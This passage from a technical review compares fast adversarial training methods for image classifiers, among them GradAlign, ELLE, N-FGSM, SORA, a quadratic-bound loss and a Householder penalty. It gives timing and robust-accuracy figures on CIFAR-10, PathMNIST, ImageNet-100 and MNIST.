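GradAlign brings back double backpropagation, since training has to differentiate the two input gradients it aligns with respect to the weights. It was meant to avoid the long training time of PGD, but in timings by You and Lee on CIFAR-10, it took 3.02 hours, while ten-step PGD training took 2.34 hours and was more robust.

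Local linearity penalties avoid the second derivative by comparing losses instead of gradients. ELLE, a method from 2024, penalises the same linearity error that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured between random perturbations of an image. Computing this error takes three more loss evaluations, all of which stay in memory until the weight update. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE took twice as long and used three times as much memory as their own one-step method. The penalty also became so large in wide networks that it caused numerical overflow and ruined some runs.

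### Repairs that cost less

Other methods change the attack instead of penalising curvature. N-FGSM (2022) starts from noise of up to twice the allowed perturbation radius and does not clip the result to that radius. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) start each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training, so an image receives something like a multi-step attack spread over several epochs.

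A comparison by You and Lee includes these methods, with and without the quadratic upper bound, a loss that You and Lee proposed. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 4090 GPU, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 94.64% | 0.00% |
| One step, random start | 0.86 | 84.32% | 43.34% |
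| ELLE-A, an adaptive form of ELLE | 0.97 | 82.14% | 43.52% |
| GradAlign | 3.02 | 82.93% | 45.75% |
| N-FGSM | 0.58 | 81.21% | 45.17% |
| N-FGSM with the quadratic bound | 0.70 | 80.76% | 47.00% |
| Saved perturbations | 0.89 | 81.48% | 48.41% |
| PGD, ten steps | 2.34 | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| PGD, ten steps, with the quadratic bound | 2.64 | 80.24% | 49.91% |

Training with saved perturbations matches the clean and robust accuracy of ten-step PGD training in 38 percent of the time, but the perturbations can take a lot of storage. At 32-bit precision, saving one for each training image takes about 0.6 gigabytes for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and would take over 600 gigabytes for ImageNet.

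The hours are only a rough guide. N-FGSM needs twice as many passes as ordinary training but took almost the same time, so the implementations probably differ in other ways. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) partly addresses this by running over twenty fast methods with the same architectures, optimisers and training schedules, and without extra data.

The quadratic bound adds little training time because it reuses the perturbation δ that the attack has already found. The bound has a term that is linear in the change in the scores. To first order, this term equals δ·g, where g is the input gradient, so the bound includes a kind of gradient penalty along the direction of the attack. Training can compute the term from the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, without computing g. For CIFAR-10, this derivative has ten numbers per image, compared with 3,072 for g, and it requires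 no extra backward pass to the pixels.

The bound's benefit depends on a sound attack. Adding the bound to one-step training with a random start lowered robust accuracy from 43.34 to 38.48 percent and clean accuracy from 84.32 to 71.13 percent. You and Lee suggest this happens because the bound smooths the loss around poorly chosen perturbations. Gradually replacing the bound with the ordinary attacked loss during training worked better for PGD, raising clean accuracy to 82.78 percent and robust accuracy to 49.02 percent, both above plain PGD training.

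SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the random start, g′ the gradient at the attacked image, and r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁. This ratio compares the slope along the attack direction after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic and its slope falls to a fraction r over a step of length α, the slope reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at

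α* = α / (1 − r)

For example, if the slope halves over a step of 5/255, the best step is 10/255. In practice, SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02, averages r over recent batches, and caps α* at twice the radius. At a radius of 8/255, the cap applies whenever r is above about 0.68. SORA then draws a separate step between zero and α* for each pixel value.

Both gradients come from backward passes that one-step training already makes, so SORA still takes four passes. The cosine similarity between the two gradients also gives early warning that accuracy against one-step attacks and accuracy against PGD will diverge. In one run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the gap in accuracy became visible.

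On CIFAR-10, SORA is no better than N-FGSM. A PreActResNet-18 reached 79.90 percent clean and 43.83 percent robust accuracy with SORA, against 79.05 and 43.95 with N-FGSM. SORA does better on other datasets when the settings are left unchanged. On the medical images of PathMNIST, it reached 35.54 percent robust accuracy and N-FGSM reached 1.90 percent. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 18.56 and 15.52 percent, and SORA's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. Retuning N-FGSM for PathMNIST helped there, but the same settings lowered its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 by nine points. Each setting a user tries, including the strength of a gradient penalty, takes another training run, which can cancel the saving from a fast method.

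These results weaken the case for using the penalty to save compute on convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, SORA and N-FGSM have higher clean and robust accuracy than the penalised PreActResNet-18 of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, and they use one fewer pass. Two-step PGD training uses one more pass than the penalty and is also more accurate on both measures, reaching 83.78 percent clean and 42.30 percent robust accuracy in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. The penalised network's weak training recipe may account for part of the gap. No one seems to have compared the penalty with the newer one-step methods on the Swin transformer.

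### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim's Householder method trains without input gradients. On MNIST, an epoch took 12.7 seconds, the equivalent of training with 2.8 PGD steps. Training with one PGD step took 7.8 seconds per epoch, and training with 40 took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long as the Householder method.

The comparison with 40-step PGD training overstates how useful the saving is. By Johnson and Rim's formula, three-step PGD training takes 13.4 seconds, nearly the same as their Householder penalty, and it is more robust to larger perturbations. When AutoAttack could change an image by up to a tenth of its ℓ2 length, accuracy was 88.47 percent with the Householder penalty, 92.75 percent with three-step PGD training and 93.69 percent with 40 steps.

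Johnson and Rim also trained their network from 25 random initialisations and chose one by validation accuracy. Training all 25 takes almost three times as long as a single 40-step PGD run with the same number of epochs.

The method may scale poorly to the networks that most robustness research uses. For each hidden layer, it sends a correction through all the later layers, so the work of the forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The tested network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, plus four ReLU layers that replaced its max-pooling, and its images had only 784 pixels. In a 50-layer network, the extra forward work could easily exceed the work of a three-step attack, unless the code shares calculations between layers. Johnson and Rim say this sharing is possible, but their timings do not use it.
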